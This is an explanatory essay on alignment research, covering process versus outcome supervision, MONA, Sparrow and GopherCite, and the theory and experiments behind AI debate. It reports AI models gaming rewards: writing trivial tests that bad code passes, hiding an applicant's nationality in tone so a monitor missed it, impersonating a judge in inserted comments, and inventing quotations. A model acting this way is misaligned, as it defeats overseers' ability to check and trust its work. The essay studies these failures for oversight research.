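Human step labels were also expensive. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that generated them automatically by sampling. The usual method is to complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is correct. This costs less than human labeling, but it makes the label depend on outcomes again.

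*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, without step labels. The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the required format. Its accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether trained on outcomes or on process, because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers want. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company had tried process reward models early on and dropped them because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct.

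Ought had expected something like this. It wrote in 2022 that training on the final result would almost always improve whatever single measure a developer cared about, and that such methods had a history of outperforming the alternatives in machine learning.

DeepSeek's success is consistent with the advice in Uesato's paper to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. Mathematics answers and code that must pass tests fit the first case well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and suggests that rewarding outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

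Uesato and colleagues had also warned that outcome training could make systems harder to understand. R1-Zero's reasoning was often difficult to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek blamed the switching on the languages in the underlying model's training data. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

Checking individual steps remains useful outside training. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes having language models verify each step of a mathematical solution given the steps before it. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a checker that tests intermediate arithmetic and citation sources while a system is producing its answer. The paper cites OpenAI's result in support.

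### What MONA kept

Google DeepMind returned to the idea for a different purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credit Uesato's paper with proposing step-level supervision for language models, but show that scoring each step is not enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards later

An early step can therefore earn credit for making a later score easier to get, even if an overseer marks every step. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains the model to maximise

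reward now + the overseer's approval

Approval here is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be. Later outcomes never affect the step's score.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing valid tests and for writing code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but wrote better programs, as judged by tests it had never seen.

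In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "right" decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor looking for such references missed the hints. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this. These experiments were artificial and had only two steps each, so they show that the problem can occur and that MONA can prevent it, but not how common it is in practice.

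The 2022 work already contained part of this. One of Uesato's training methods treated each reasoning step as a separate episode, and the paper argued that judging actions one at a time removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback. MONA turns that argument into a general method and tests it. MONA also rules out step labels derived from outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model then completed the loan task, the hidden use of nationality came back.

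MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user. It also discourages good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, like the 2016 move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. For these reasons, MONA's creators advise against training today's systems this way and propose it for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

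## Did the work help with overseeing superhuman systems, or mainly make products safer?

Most of the team's experiments dealt with faults that an ordinary rater can recognise, so they did little directly to help people oversee systems more capable than themselves. Its work on debate was aimed at such systems, but it published only theory on debate before Irving left. The first evidence that debate training makes a model less likely to learn to fool a weaker judge came from Google DeepMind in August 2026, and so far it covers only mathematics.

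### The criticism

RLHF fails where raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Sparrow's rules made human judgements more precise, but they prohibit things anyone can recognise, such as a threat or a claim to have a body. A critic can therefore say that the team improved RLHF only where it already worked.

Glaese and colleagues conceded much of this in the Sparrow paper. They wrote that their methods were "limited to instance harms detectable by raters without significant help". An instance harm is one that a person could recognise from a single output, unlike a bias that shows up only across many. The limit to harms that raters can detect without much help matters more here. For example, if a summary of a building survey leaves out a damaged wall, a rater who hasn't read the survey needs help to notice the omission, even though the summary is a single output.

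No prominent critic seems to have made this argument against Irving's team by name, though it has been made about alignment work in general. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) pointed out that alignment makes AI systems more useful as well as less dangerous, and that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make them useful. They concluded that governments and charities should favour work that mainly reduces large risks. They also warned of a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for a company to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A chatbot that rarely insults anyone but misleads people in ways they can't detect could be in that position.

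Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland came closer to discussing the team in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). They criticised Anthropic's training of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, saying that it might make current models less obviously misaligned but didn't seem to help with aligning AGI. The same objection would apply to Sparrow, which appeared shortly afterwards, because its goals were adapted from that Anthropic work. But Larsen and Lifland found DeepMind's technical alignment work promising. They thought it addressed the core difficulties, and they listed Irving's research on debate as part of it. They objected to DeepMind as a company, because it was one of the organisations closest to AGI and was adding to the race.

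### The reply from Sparrow's authors

Glaese and colleagues said they chose dialogue partly to build experience and infrastructure for supervising AI through dialogue. They thought people often need to talk a case through before they can judge it. Their example was a Sparrow reply to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. One author objected that the reply assumed the user was a woman. A second showed that it didn't, and the first agreed that the reply was good. Then another author noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male" without making clear that it had no gender. Four researchers needed several turns to assess a few lines of chat, and they expected that capable models could eventually supply such corrections.

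The team described Sparrow as work on "width", meaning many rules and many topics. "Depth" would come later and require multi-step reasoning, debate, and research on how people judge arguments. This matches the plan that Irving and Shah had published four months earlier, so it wasn't an excuse made up afterward. But the criticism is about the work the team had done, and "depth" was work it still intended to do.

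GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), is the best evidence in the team's favour from that period. Software confirms that a quotation appears word for word in its source, and a human rater decides whether it supports the answer. Raters judged the answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions and 67% on a set that called for longer explanations. When the system declined the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

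This made raters' work easier because they no longer had to search for the evidence themselves. But it helps them much less with checking what an answer omits than with checking what it includes. A summary of the building survey could quote ten reassuring sentences accurately and still leave out the wall. The GopherCite paper called quotation "just one tool" and said that overcoming its limitations would take significant further research.

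None of the nine works the team listed in May 2022 trained language models to debate. The Sparrow paper described the early evidence on simpler forms of help as mixed. In one study, model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, but in another, explanations did not make people more accurate.

### Sparrow and products

The other half of the criticism, that the work made products safer, is only partly right. Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", and DeepMind doesn't seem to have released Sparrow. Google's chatbot Bard used LaMDA when it launched in 2023, and it isn't clear whether Sparrow's methods reached Bard or its successor, Gemini. The documented effects on products are that Anthropic adapted Sparrow's rules for Claude and that Google cites the team's red-teaming paper in its account of testing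 Gemini.

The successor team at Google DeepMind thinks it may have made the opposite mistake. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team had avoided current priorities for Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed like poor analogies for future risks. In a 2026 recruitment post, Google DeepMind said this had probably made the team late to useful work on present systems. The team now works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because it expects current models to resemble the ones that will speed up AI research.

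### How debate could help a weaker judge

Debate is the part of the agenda that most directly addresses answers people can't check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

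In one of their examples, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The complete case for either place is a tree of points and replies too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows a single path through it, and each debater steers towards the other's weakest point. If a strong opponent can't find a path that defeats an answer, the judge has some reason to think there isn't one. Similarly, a beginner at Go can tell who won a game by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

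Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below one million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob picks a false one. She then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

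Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if they take an astronomical amount of time. A judge who checks answers directly can handle only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The researchers called this comparison an analogy and didn't expect real models to reach the PSPACE limit. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Debaters revealed a few pixels to a classifier that couldn't see the rest, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

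### Debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theory, both debaters had unlimited computing power. Without it, Bob may suspect that Alice's count of primes is wrong but have no practical way to tell which half contains the error. An honest debater could then lose because arguing honestly takes too much computation.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that assumption for one class of problems. In outline, one debater lays out a long chain of reasoning, the other disputes a step, and a person judges only a small part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T × log T, while the number of human judgements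 stays fixed however long the task is.

They gave the example of a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Paying experts to read every draft in full would be too expensive, but with this method a rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences. They also extended the proof to human judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question.

The guarantee assumes that the models can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time and care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. The assumption fits a long calculation better than a forecast that a model makes by recognising patterns in a vast amount of data. They also note that the method makes debate a form of process supervision.

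Outside researchers have built on the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes it as the most closely related earlier work, and replaces the two competing systems with one. A proof that an honest debater can win doesn't show that training will produce one, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight.

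### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate with Christiano, described a further difficulty, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 500 technical claims. At least one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Her opponent, Bob, may know that the conclusion is wrong, but he has to choose a claim to attack and will probably choose a true one. Alice then looks honest to the judge.

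*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes Bob's task. Irving was by then at the UK AI Security Institute, while Brown-Cohen was still at Google DeepMind. As Shah and Farquhar explain it, Bob now gives a probability for each claim instead of picking one, and Alice has to say which probability is unreasonable. She can't do this if she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either.

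This works only when the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors about the individual claims don't overturn it. Suppose the 500 claims are independent and must all be true. If Bob gives each a probability of 99.8%, the conclusion has about a 37% chance of being true. At 99.99% each, it has a 95% chance. No judge could reliably tell 99.8% from 99.99%, so the debate wouldn't settle whether the conclusion is true. Irving has added that the two debaters need similar knowledge and ability, since a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

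Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler method for the same class of problems. In a version of their example, Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a question support her view, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten. If she lists only 50 papers, a single false claim is enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. Under the new rules, she loses if he objects that her argument is too fragile.

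A paper may itself rest on further claims, so the process can repeat over several layers. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false claim at each layer, his chance of following the lie through d layers is at least

(1/ρ)^d

With ρ = 4 and three layers, each attempt has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie. Sixty-four attempts would expose it about 63% of the time, and a few hundred would almost certainly do so. By comparison, three layers of 99 claims have 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. Every earlier theoretical paper on debate had treated it that way, so handling more problems will require a different assumption.

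Many important arguments are fragile in this sense. For example, a building is safe only if every load-bearing wall is sound. Debate can still work if Bob knows which wall is damaged, but these methods offer no guarantee when neither debater can find the flaw in a fragile argument.

Also in 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl and others, including Irving, sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a particular system is safe) based on debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists the assumptions behind it. Debate has to give a reward signal that developers can trust, and the safety case also depends on assumptions about how training converges, how widely models explore, and whether they can obfuscate. The sketch is useful because it identifies questions that experiments still have to answer.

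### Experiments with weaker judges

Google DeepMind kept working on debate after Irving left. Its 2025 safety plan includes amplified (or scalable) oversight as one way to build an aligned model. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists amplified oversight among the company's safety teams, and Shah and Farquhar say that team spends most of its effort on debate experiments.

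The first large test came in 2024, when Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in earlier studies, where the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These results were disappointing for the agenda, although the experiment used existing models without training them to debate.

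Elasky and colleagues later found a condition that may explain some of the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, and the critic helped the judge in three of them. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits Irving's view in 2022 that self-criticism mattered more than the details of debate.

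OpenAI had already tried the simpler approach with CriticGPT, a 2024 model that writes critiques of code. The critiques helped people find bugs, though the model sometimes invented problems. The CriticGPT paper's lead author, Nat McAleese, and a co-author, Maja Trebacz, had both been joint first authors on DeepMind's Sparrow paper. They brought experience from DeepMind, but OpenAI had published its own work on self-critique before Sparrow appeared, so the idea need not have come from them.

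The strongest evidence for debate as a training method comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Its lead authors include Rory Greig, who had worked on Sparrow. The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the answer and earned the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set either reward.

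Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 60% of the way through training, the model did this almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That matters more, because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

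The experiment also revealed a serious weakness. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The results count against the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with judges like these. Kenton and colleagues also point out that mathematics has clear right answers, and that persuasive but false arguments may be much harder to resist on questions of value or judgement.

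People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Guessing would have given 50%. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy.

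Irving thinks that experiments since 2018, with or without debate, have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, which have flaws that nobody can find. He was referring to earlier studies, but the 2026 experiments don't seem to have tested for such arguments either. A method could therefore do well in all of these experiments and still fail when a capable system makes an obfuscated argument. At the UK institute, Irving wanted more experiments with human judges and new datasets designed to provoke these arguments.
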